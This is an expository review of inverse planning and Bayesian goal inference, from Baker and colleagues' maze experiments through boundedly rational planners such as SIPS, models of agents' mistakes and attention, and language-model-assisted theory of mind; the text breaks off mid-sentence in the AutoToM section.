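# Inferring the goals of boundedly rational agents that trade efficiency against side effects and reliability

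## What does it mean to infer a goal by inverse planning?

Inverse planning is a way of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a dot in an animation. An observer assumes that the agent plans its actions more or less sensibly, and looks for the goal that would have led such a planner to act this way. Cognitive scientists use inverse planning as a theory of how people interpret one another's actions, and computer scientists use it to build machines that recognise what someone is trying to do.

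Inverse planning is a mathematical version of an older idea, that we expect others to pursue their desires efficiently, given what they believe about the world. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) attributes this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra found a similar expectation in infants of six to twelve months who watched shapes move on a screen. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could infer the third.

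### Goals, rewards, policies and planners

An agent stands in a corridor, with destination A five steps to the east and destination B five steps to the west. It can step east or west, and each step has a cost of 1.

A *goal* is an outcome the agent plans to bring about, such as standing at A. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. An agent bound for A might receive −1 for every step until it arrives, and 0 afterwards. A *utility function* is the agent's overall scoring of plans or outcomes, which includes the value of the goal and the weights the agent puts on time, damage and the chance of failure. Two agents can share the goal of reaching A but have different utility functions, if one would trample a flowerbed to get there sooner and the other would walk round it.

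A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, possibly with probabilities, such as "step east nine times out of ten". A *planner* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward or utility function into a policy. The observer sees only the behaviour that the policy produces, which depends on both the reward function and the planner. A bad planner can turn an ordinary reward function into a very odd policy, so the observer can't infer a goal from behaviour without assuming something about the planner.

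Modellers usually describe the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state includes the hole, the stroke number and the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, the probabilities describe where the ball may land, and each shot has a reward of −1. A modeller can also leave out the goal and define the task by its rewards alone. In *Planning and Plan Recognition*, Geffner (2011) points out that the best policy is then the one that collects the most reward, with later rewards counting for less, but that the version with explicit goals is strictly more general.

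### Bayes' rule and one step east

The observer's calculation fits on one line:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The observer infers the goal using Bayes' rule. The prior, P(goal), is how probable the observer thought each goal was before seeing the agent act. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed actions. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, P(goal | actions).

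All the psychology sits in the likelihood. If the observer assumed a perfect planner, any wasteful step would have probability zero, and a single stumble would eliminate the true goal for good. The standard remedy is to assume a *Boltzmann-rational agent*, which picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so that better options are likelier but worse ones remain possible. When the value of a step is minus the cost C of taking it and then finishing the journey by the cheapest route, this becomes

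P(step | goal) = exp(−β C(step, goal)) / Σ exp(−β C(step′, goal))

where the sum runs over all the steps the agent could have taken. The number β, the *rationality parameter*, sets how closely the agent follows its values. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer and closer to always choosing the best option. Notation varies, which can trip up a reader moving between papers. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calls β a temperature, although a larger β there means a more orderly agent. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, divide by their temperature, so that a larger value means a more random one.

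Now let the agent in the corridor step east. If its goal is A, the step east begins a journey of total cost 5, while a step west would have begun one of cost 7 (one step the wrong way, then six back). With β = 1 the probability of stepping east is

exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−7)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881.

If the agent's goal is B, the costs swap and the same step has probability 0.119. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.881 × 0.5 divided by (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5), which is again 0.881. The posterior equals the likelihood here only because the example's symmetry makes the two likelihoods add up to 1.

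The step was 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4, times as probable under A as under B. A second step east multiplies the odds in favor of A by 7.4 again, to about 54.6 to 1, which raises the posterior for A to 0.982.

Three variations show where the observer's confidence comes from.

- Suppose the observer had assumed β = 0.5. The same first step would put A at only 0.731, and it would take the second step to reach 0.881. In this corridor, halving β doubles the number of steps the observer needs for a given level of confidence.
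- Suppose instead that β = 1 but the observer began by giving A only one chance in ten. The posterior for A would be 0.451 after one step and 0.858 after two.
- Suppose the agent steps east and then back west. The two steps cancel exactly, and the observer is back at 0.5.

The last case should look slightly wrong. An observer who saw a walker set off one way, stop and turn round would hardly conclude that they had learned nothing, and might think the walker had changed their mind. The formula cannot represent a change of mind because it assumes one fixed goal throughout.

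### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues set out to test whether people's own inferences follow this kind of calculation, and which kinds of goal people have in mind when they make them. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. The three explanations correspond to three models:

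- M1 gives the agent a single fixed goal, so that any detour has to count as noise.
- M2 lets the goal change after each action with probability γ.
- M3 lets the agent have a subgoal on the way to its final goal, with a parameter κ for how readily the observer supposes one.

A simple heuristic, H, served as a rival model. Under H, the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. H is equivalent to M2 with γ set to 1, so earlier moves carry no weight. In the corridor, after one step east and one step west, H would give A a probability of 0.119.

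In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched a dot move through a maze on a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible destinations marked A, B and C. The instructions described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap in it. The animation stopped partway, and the participants picked the most likely destination and rated the others relative to it. There were 99 stimuli. The models received the same scenes, with a penalty of 1 for each straight move or pause and √2 for each diagonal move.

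The second experiment showed 16 participants the whole path and then asked what goal the alien had at some earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four journeys by the same alien and then judged whether, from a new starting place, it would take a direct route or one that passed through a suspected subgoal. The models predicted the alien's route by averaging the likely routes over all the goals, weighting each goal by its posterior probability.

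Baker and colleagues scored each model by how well its output correlated with people's average ratings, using a resampling procedure to guard against favoring models just for having more parameters.

| | M1, fixed goal | M2, changing goal | M3, subgoals | H, last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal so far | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicted route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

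The full calculation's correlation of 0.97 is impressive, but H, a rule of thumb that uses only the last move, reached 0.96. From the first row alone, one could fairly doubt that inverse planning adds much. H does well because on most paths the last move points to the same destination as the whole history. The trials where the two differ are more informative. In some of these, the dot went round a wall although there was a gap in it, and then made a move that suited A and B equally. H rates the two destinations about the same. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an agent bound for B would have gone through the gap. To learn from a route the agent had not taken, they needed some idea of how it planned. All of H's large errors came from these trials.

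The third experiment separates the models far more clearly. M1 always predicted the direct route. Baker and colleagues had to extend M2 and H before either could make predictions, and both interpreted every apparent subgoal as a whim and so predicted more whims. M3 matched people's judgments that a detour is deliberate when it is long and when the agent passes through the same spot from several starting places.

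In the first experiment, M1 fitted people's judgments best with β = 0.5, M2 with β = 2 and M3 with β = 2.5, even though the paths and the people were the same. M1 needed a lower β, meaning a noisier agent, because it could explain a detour only as noise. The fitted β therefore depends partly on how noisily the agent acts and partly on what the observer's list of goals fails to explain. It also varies with the task. The best value for M2 fell to 0.5 in the second experiment, where the instructions said that "the scientists are not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Baker and colleagues suspect that this wording led people to expect noisier aliens.

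No single model matched people's judgments best in every experiment, which raises the question of how people know what kind of goal to look for. Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of each experiment's full set of paths under each model. In every experiment, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also matched people's judgments best. Observers may therefore infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself, though this explanation came after the results.

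The experiments show that people's judgments agree with the models, but not that either is right about real agents. The experimenters drew the alien's paths, so there was no real goal to check the judgments against. The models were also given the agent's costs, which depended only on distance. Nobody told the participants this. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that people assume it anyway, and say that future research should test the assumption.

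### What the observer already has to know

Two other research traditions also infer purpose from behaviour, and the labels overlap. The reference entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists "plan recognition" as a synonym for its subject, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) says that, on one view, the human ability to read minds is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning. The methods are easiest to tell apart by what each assumes is known.

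In inverse planning as Baker and colleagues practise it, the observer knows how the world works, the agent's penalty for each action and roughly how the agent plans. The observer doesn't know the agent's goal, but has a prior over a manageable set of possible goals. Later versions assume less about what the agent knows. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) treats the agent as seeing only part of its surroundings, so the observer must infer its beliefs together with its goal. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses such joint inferences in a model of when watching someone else is worthwhile.

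*Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes less knowledge of what the agent wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The observer has to infer the whole function rather than choose from a list of destinations. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains that the reward function is typically unknown, the transition probabilities may be known, and the observer assumes that the expert is acting at least nearly optimally. Because the problem is so open, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

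Plan recognition with classical planners works from actions back to goals. Older systems matched actions against a library of known plans, as Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning as Goal Recognition*. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a description of the available actions, their effects and their costs. Their method assumes that each action's effects are certain, that agent and observer both know the starting situation, and that the observer has a list of possible goals. The observer may have seen only some of the agent's actions. A goal stays on the list if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order.

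This filters out goals rather than weighing the evidence for them. In the corridor, a single step east rules out B because no shortest route to B includes that step. A step back west then rules out A too, leaving the observer with no explanation.

A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, repaired this. For each goal they run an ordinary planner twice, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once for the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

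P(observations | goal) / P(no such observations | goal) = exp(−βΔ)

and Bayes' rule does the rest. The formula is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to whole plans instead of single steps. The difference is small but real. Every possible route to A includes the step east out of the starting square, so that step has probability 1 if the goal is A, against 0.119 if it is B. The posterior for A after one step is therefore 0.893 and not 0.881. The method also takes a shortcut by counting only the cheapest plan of each sort. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one of them fits the observations, it treats a match as an even bet, when the chance should be one in four.

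Unlike the maze experiments, these tests had a right answer, because Ramírez and Geffner generated the actions from a hidden goal and checked whether the method found it. In one domain, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the method used an optimal planner and a tenth of the actions were visible, the hidden word always ranked first, but an average of six words shared that rank. That number fell to 1.13 when all the actions were visible. The simulated agent in this domain followed an optimal plan, so the result shows how well the method does when its assumptions about the agent are close to true.

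The list of possible goals can be long and complex. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) let a robot consider any goal that it can write as a small computer program, and infer the program from one to three demonstrations. They note that with so many hypotheses, many programs describe the same demonstration, and the search makes no progress without a prior.

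### Two difficulties

All these methods lean on a picture of the agent that is too simple in two respects.

Real agents also plan imperfectly in ways that β does not describe. A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the exact value of every option but makes random errors in choosing among them. A *boundedly rational agent* pursues its goals sensibly but with limited search, foresight, attention or knowledge, so its mistakes follow a pattern. For example, it may use its only key on the nearest door because it has not looked far enough ahead to see that it will need the key later. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) draw this contrast between noisy actors and limited planners in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They add that the standard approach also burdens the observer, who must work out the optimal solution for every possible goal before judging any of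 them.

Agents care about more than reaching the goal quickly. Developmental psychologists such as Liu and Spelke (2016) say people assume that others maximise rewards *and* minimise costs, and this assumption doesn't limit costs to distance. Persiani and Hellström study robots that deliberately take less efficient routes so that a human onlooker can tell where they are heading. Other agents take a detour to avoid a *side effect*, a result of the plan that was not the agent's reason for choosing it, such as a trampled flowerbed. Others take a longer road because the short one floods, which improves *reliability*, the probability that a plan reaches its goal. An observer who counts only steps will attribute all these detours to noise, a change of mind or an errand.

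## How can an observer infer the goal of an agent that plans only part of the way?

In the corridor, a locked door stands just in front of destination A, and the key is two steps west of the agent, on the way to B. The agent wants to reach A but hasn't noticed the door, so it walks four steps east and stops at the door. Almost anyone watching would conclude that it wants to reach A.

An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent learns nothing about the goal from this walk. Such an agent would know that the best route to A starts by going west to fetch the key, and it would also go west if it wanted B. Each step east is a mistake under both goals and has the same probability, 0.119, under each (with β = 1, as before), so after four steps the posterior for A is still 0.5.

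The observer can also allow for an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose an agent bound for A overlooks the door one time in five, and then heads straight for A with the usual rate of stray steps. The walk has a probability of about 0.12 if the goal is A (0.2 × 0.881⁴) and 0.0002 if it is B (0.119⁴), so the odds in favor of A are about 600 to 1. A single planning lapse explains all four steps, whereas action noise can explain them only as four separate stray steps.

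Backtracking causes similar trouble. When the agent goes back for the key, a person sees that it has realised something. An observer that assumes action noise treats the walk back as another run of accidents, so it is slow to conclude anything from it. Failure is a bigger problem, because if the agent breaks its only key, no route to A remains and the formula has no remaining cost to use. Yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans they have just watched fail, which suggests that the infants can still tell what the adults were trying to do.

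### An agent with a search budget

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues moved the errors out of the agent's actions and into its planning. Their agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It draws a search budget η, the number of states it will examine before it stops planning.
2. It searches outwards from its current state, looking for a way to the goal.
3. If the budget runs out first, it settles for a partial plan that leads to the last state it examined, and carries that out.
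4. When it reaches the end of the plan, or lands in a state the plan did not foresee, it draws a new budget and searches again. Until then it follows the plan and does no more thinking.

The budget follows a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After each state it examines, the agent continues with probability q, and the search ends the r-th time it fails to continue. With r = 1, the most likely outcome is to give up at once. With a larger r, medium budgets are the most likely, and very short and very long searches are rare. The experiments mostly used r = 2 and q = 0.95, for which the average budget is 38 states and the most likely is 18 or 19.

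The search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding cheap routes. A\* scores each state s that it could examine next by

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of the path from the agent's current position to s, and h(s, g) is an estimate, called a heuristic, of the distance still to go from s to the goal g. Ordinary A\* always examines ("expands") the state with the lowest f. The noisy version picks s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), so a larger γ makes the search more erratic.

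In the corridor, a sensible procedure of this kind can produce a foolish plan. Let h count the squares between the agent and A, ignoring the door. Every square to the east then has f = 5, while the first square to the west has f = 7, so the search explores east first. A search of five states gets only as far as the locked door, and the agent walks up to it. A search of 14 states would have found the key and the whole route. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, about one search in six stops before reaching 14 states. The randomness of the budget also matters. An agent whose budget was always five would walk back and forth between the door and its starting place forever, because each new search would stop too early to find the key.

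In most of the experiments γ was 0.1, which makes a state one step better than another about 22,000 times as likely to be examined first. The search noise therefore does little more than break ties, and most of the agent's mistakes come from a short search budget combined with an over-optimistic heuristic. An agent can make up for a poor heuristic by searching longer, and can get by with less search if its heuristic is good.

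### Running the planner backwards

The observer must infer a goal, a series of plans and a series of budgets from the actions alone. There are too many combinations to add up, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the answer with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS). It keeps a collection of weighted guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a plan the agent might be following to reach it. The estimated probability of a goal is the share of the total weight on guesses with that goal.

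The observer starts with guesses that each pair a goal drawn from the prior with an empty plan. Each time the agent acts, the observer checks whether each guess already contains a planned action for that moment. If a guess has none, the observer runs the noisy search with a newly drawn budget and adds the result to that guess's plan; otherwise, the plan continues unchanged. This saves computation because the observer plans only as far ahead as the imagined agent does.

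The observer then multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of seeing what it saw if that guess were right. The agent in this model always carries out its plan exactly, so this probability allows only for observation errors. On a grid, a guess that puts the agent one square from its true position has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000.

Most guesses soon become useless, so the observer resamples and rejuvenates them. *Resampling* drops guesses with little weight and duplicates those with a lot, and the observer does it whenever the weight is concentrated on too few guesses. *Rejuvenation* then changes some of the remaining guesses in one of two ways. The observer may propose a new goal, favoring goals that look close to the agent's current position, which can bring back a goal it dropped too soon. Or it may find roughly where the guessed plan diverged from the agent's actual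 path and replan from there. The observer uses a standard acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) to decide whether to keep each change, so that the changes don't distort the probabilities.

### The agent that wastes its key

The method does best on a test case set in a maze with three colored gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one scene, the agent wants the blue gem, which takes more keys to reach than it is carrying. It picks up one key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, and uses its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem, which it can now never reach.

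SIPS favors no gem when the agent picks up the key. Red becomes unlikely when the agent walks past the red gem's door, and SIPS infers blue when the agent turns towards the blue gem's first door, slightly before the mistake becomes irreversible. SIPS still infers blue after the agent fails, because its heuristic ignores doors. Any state close to the blue gem therefore looks promising, and a short search would produce a partial plan that uses up the only key to get closer.

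Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two older methods on the same scene. The first, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, computed a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal and applied Bayes' rule. It gave the red gem the highest probability, and its probabilities stopped changing once the key was gone, because no goal could be reached. The second, an adaptation of Ramírez and Geffner's plan recognition, ruled out the red gem before the plan failed, but then treated all three gems as equally likely, because it assumes that every goal can still be achieved.

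In another scene, the agent unlocks a door, finds that it needs a second key and goes back for it. SIPS first gave the yellow gem the highest probability of being the goal, then switched to the blue gem as soon as the agent turned back. People's judgments changed in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning still gave yellow the highest probability after the agent turned back, and its correlation with people's judgments was 0.80.

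Across ten paths, six of them clumsy or failed, inferences from SIPS correlated with people's average judgments at 0.89, and those from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning at 0.51. The gap is large, but the study had only eight participants according to the main text, or five according to the supplement. The baseline also had a flaw unrelated to where the noise belongs. It gave the agent a reward only at the goal and discounted that reward by a tenth for every step of delay, so the differences in value between steps shrank with distance, and the method tended to infer that the nearest gem was the goal. A version with a fixed cost per step, like the one in the corridor, would not have had this flaw.

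### Accuracy, speed and mismatched planners

The larger tests covered four tasks, including the gem task. In the other three, a taxi delivered a passenger, an agent stacked lettered blocks into one of five words, and a simulated intruder had 20 possible combinations of attacks on computer servers. Some agents followed optimal plans, and the rest used the search-budget planner.

The ordinary baseline had trouble because most of these tasks have far too many states to solve in full. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added an "oracle" version, which received all the test paths in advance so that it could concentrate on the states that mattered. An observer working in real time could not have those paths in advance. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

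| | SIPS | Ordinary baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion detection (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

At this late stage the oracle beat SIPS on all four tasks, and the ordinary baseline also beat it on the small taxi task. SIPS did better earlier on, though not on every task. After a quarter of the path in the gem maze, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, against 44% for the oracle, but in intrusion detection the oracle already led by 94% to 65%. The running times come from different machines and programming languages, so only large differences are informative. The number of states examined is a fairer measure. In the gem maze, SIPS examined about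 2,100 states and the ordinary baseline about 250,000.

SIPS also tended to give the true goal a higher probability. Halfway through the intrusion task it averaged 0.87, while the oracle averaged 0.24 despite ranking the right goal first every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that randomness lies in planning, which makes a few actions strong evidence. The baseline's settings must have contributed too. With β = 1, a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of a tenth per step, an agent in the plain corridor five steps from its goal would choose the right direction only 53% of the time. An observer who expects such random behaviour can't quickly become confident about the goal.

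High confidence can also be misplaced. On the clumsier intrusion paths, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.41, as would happen if it were certain of the right goal in four cases out of five and certain of a wrong one in the fifth. These tests left out rejuvenation, which is slow and hard to tune, so SIPS could not recover the true goal once resampling had eliminated it.

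In the supplement, the adapted plan-recognition method, which failed when the key was wasted, ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did on every task after three quarters of the path. It did so 83% of the time on the clumsy gem-maze paths, compared with 70% for SIPS, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. Most of the tasks don't allow irreversible failure, so the tables barely test the situation SIPS was built for. The evidence that SIPS copes with failure is still limited to a few chosen scenes.

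All this assumes that the observer has the right planner. For the clumsy paths it had exactly the right one, since the same model with the same parameters had generated them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried agents that differed from the observer's assumptions, again measuring how often the true goal came first after three quarters of the path:

| Agent | Gem maze | Block words |
|---|---|---|
| As the observer assumes | 73% | 87% |
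| Shorter searches (q = 0.8) | 53% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |
| Five human volunteers | 79% | 73% |

A mismatch between the agent's heuristic and the one the observer assumes does not always reduce accuracy. When the maze agents estimated distances better than the observer assumed, accuracy rose to 90%, because better planners behave more predictably. When the block-stacking agents used a crude heuristic that counted the unfinished parts of the goal, accuracy fell to 43%. Giving the observer the same heuristic did not help (37%), so those agents probably behaved too erratically to interpret. According to the supplement, whether observers need a good model of other people's heuristics is an open question.

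The human result is encouraging, but the procedure saved a volunteer's actions once the volunteer had reached the goal, so the data seem to omit paths on which someone got stuck and gave up. Those paths would be the most interesting ones here.

### Mistaken goals and slips

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, gave the same agent two more ways to go wrong besides planning too little. At each step it may, with a small probability, confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with blocks aims for "paer". It may later correct this mistake. It may also do something other than what it had planned.

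The length of a detour helps to distinguish a slip from a failure to plan ahead. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house may just have made a slip, but someone who reaches the bus stop before turning back must have left without thinking about keys.

In the first experiment, 18 people (after two exclusions) watched 16 journeys through the gem maze and repeatedly chose the gem or gems they thought likeliest to be the goal. In one journey, the agent wasted a key on the first of two doors to the red gem. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the agent could no longer reach it. At the same moment, the Boltzmann model lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem still reachable without a key. Over all 16 journeys, the full model's correlation with people's average judgments was 0.87.

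The second experiment used a block-stacking task and included 27 people after five exclusions. The correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", both people and the full model inferred "pear" at once. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely than "pear", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

In the maze, models with only action noise did slightly better than the full model on journeys that contained only slips. With the blocks, other models did slightly better than the full model on both planning mistakes and slips. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this is because those mistakes took only one or two actions to undo, so they could be mistaken for slips. This fits the door calculation, since action noise is a tolerable explanation for one wrong step but a very poor one for ten.

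In the block task, the full model fitted best with a 5% chance of a slip at each step. Removing either mistaken goals or limited planning from the model raised the best-fitting value to 20%. The extra slips accounted for behavior that the rest of the model could not explain, as the fitted β did in Baker and colleagues' mazes.

People may not need to identify an agent's mistake to infer its goal. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether the agent had made a mistake, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but identified slips accurately only 20% of the time. They still judged the agent's goal well. As in Baker and colleagues' experiments, though, the researchers had designed the journeys and decided which kind of mistake each one contained.

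### Agents that overlook things

So far, the observer has known the agent's costs and inferred its goal. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead assume that the observer knows the whole reward function, and use behaviour to infer what the agent pays attention to.

Their agent begins each episode by choosing which objects to include in its mental picture of the scene. It then plans perfectly, as if no other objects existed. The value of a picture is the reward its plan would actually earn, minus 1 for each object in the picture. A driver overtaking on a highway should therefore picture the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but not the one parked at the roadside. The model represents habit as a weight λ for each type of object, positive for types the driver tends to notice and negative for types the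 driver tends to ignore. The probability of choosing a picture is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its value and its objects' weights.

In a small driving game, the agent earns 100 points for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty but makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a weak habit of driving over ice (a weight of −10) drives over a patch where slipping would do little harm, but avoids one beside parked cars. With a stronger habit (a weight of −100), it drives over both because the habit outweighs the danger.

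Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights, recorded 125 journeys for each, and estimated the weights that best explained the behaviour. They recovered the weights for cones and ice well, but those for parked cars poorly. Hitting a parked car is penalised so heavily that almost every driver attends to parked cars, whatever its habits, so an observer can learn little about those habits from how it drives.

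Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an observer who doesn't model attention could explain a driver's behavior equally well by assuming unusual preferences. They used inverse reinforcement learning to fit 100 journeys by a driver who tends to ignore ice. They supplied the true rewards and let the method add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and adjust the driver's randomness and discounting of the future. The original driver had used two icy gaps between cones about equally often. The fitted driver mostly used the first, behaved more erratically, and sometimes never arrived. So adding a preference for ice doesn't always reproduce the behavior of a driver who fails to notice it. However, the test covered only one hand-picked scene and two kinds of bonus, and a richer reward function might have come closer. The later discussion of unknown rationality covers the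 separate problem of how often an observer can mistake a limit for a preference.

The method also worked in a realistic simulator built on recorded traffic, where Banerjee and colleagues recovered three attentional habits of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short journeys each, about 12 minutes of driving in total per driver. All the drivers whose attention they estimated were artificial, and each kept the same mental picture for a whole episode, whereas a human driver would surely revise theirs if a child ran into the road.

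### Foresight that changes with the situation

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) jointly infer a person's reward function and how far ahead the person looks, rather than assuming the observer knows the reward. They let that distance vary from moment to moment.

Their method trains several artificial agents that share one reward function but differ in planning depth. An agent of depth 5 learns from the rewards of the next five steps and relies on a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Training compares the agents' moves with people's and adjusts the reward function and the agents until the two sets of moves are hard to tell apart. A second stage keeps the agents fixed and learns which mixture of depths best predicts what people do in each situation.

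Kim and colleagues applied this to 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They held back some of the maps and traffic scenarios for testing and measured how often each method's top prediction matched the person's next action.

| | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
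| Depth varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the gain for the pedestrians came from having any limit on foresight, while about half of the gain for the drivers came from letting that limit vary within an episode. Direct imitation, which learns to copy people's actions, predicted behaviour better than any method that infers a reward. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also did better than those methods. The most accurate predictions therefore came from methods that do not explain behaviour by a goal.

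For an observer who wants to know people's goals, the inferred reward functions matter more than the predicted actions. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred with limited foresight had an average correlation with those inferred under unlimited foresight of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better. In these tasks, the assumption about foresight clearly affected how well the method predicted actions but only modestly affected the inferred rewards. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the comparison can't show which version was closer to them.

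The inferred depths should be interpreted with caution. Near a vehicle, the pedestrians' behaviour shifted towards that of the shallower agents and the drivers' towards that of the deeper ones. Among drivers, the size of this shift correlated with self-reported impulsivity (0.42 after allowing for their scores in the game), but the corresponding result for pedestrians was not statistically significant. The drivers' measured shift was also only weakly reproducible between training runs. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should make them look less far ahead.

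### When nobody supplies the list of goals

Except in the last two studies, every observer in this section has chosen from a short list of goals. Real observers have to think of the possibilities themselves. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from the block-stacking game. Participants could guess any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each scene had between 145 and 807 possible goals.

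Their model bases its candidate goals on what the agent has already built. If the blocks "ink" are in place, a statistical model of English spelling suggests words that contain them, such as "pink". Inverse planning then checks whether the agent's actions make sense for each suggestion. If the agent now puts a "t" on top of the "p", the observer rejects "pink", because someone who wanted to spell it would be unlikely to cover the block they needed next. At every step the observer adds a few new suggestions, updates the weights of the old ones and keeps only a small number. The weights include a correction for how likely the spelling model was to suggest each word, so that words it suggests more readily get no unfair advantage.

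The agent in this version still plans on a limited budget, but the noise is back in its actions. It chooses them by the Boltzmann rule, using the costs it estimates during its search.

One hundred people each watched eight of the 16 scenes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the participants' guesses with those of three methods, scoring overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and spelling suggestions without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. People's overlap with one another was only 0.44. The differences between the methods are small, but the best match came from a version that kept two guesses at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people consider hundreds of words.

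For example, when the agent was spelling "chump", most people were distracted by "jump" and "hump" and didn't think of the word until the last step. The exhaustive method gave "chump" a noticeable probability earlier. The combined method missed it as people did, because it can't give weight to a word that hasn't been suggested.

The shortcut was no less accurate on average. With the faster type of search, the exhaustive method took 7.3 seconds per action and gave the true word an average probability of 0.153, while keeping 20 guesses took 0.44 seconds and gave 0.173. An approximation can beat the exhaustive method because that method is exact only relative to its assumptions about how common each word is and how the agent plans. With only two guesses the average was just as good, but individual runs varied a great deal.

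The model resembled people more when it had a larger search budget. But A\*, the more sophisticated search central to the 2020 model, fitted people's guesses slightly worse than a plain search outwards in all directions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this as a hint that people don't simulate the details of someone else's search when there are many goals to consider. People may need only a rough idea of what a short search would find.

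### Letting a language model build the agent

Even this observer needs a researcher to describe the blocks, the moves and what the agent can see. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to do that work. The system reads a story and a question about a character's mind, then automatically selects which mental states to include.

It starts with as few as possible and considers only the latest moment in the story. The language model suggests a handful of possible values for each unknown, such as what the character saw or wants, and estimates the probabilities that link them. Ordinary Bayesian arithmetic then gives an answer. The system scores the result by

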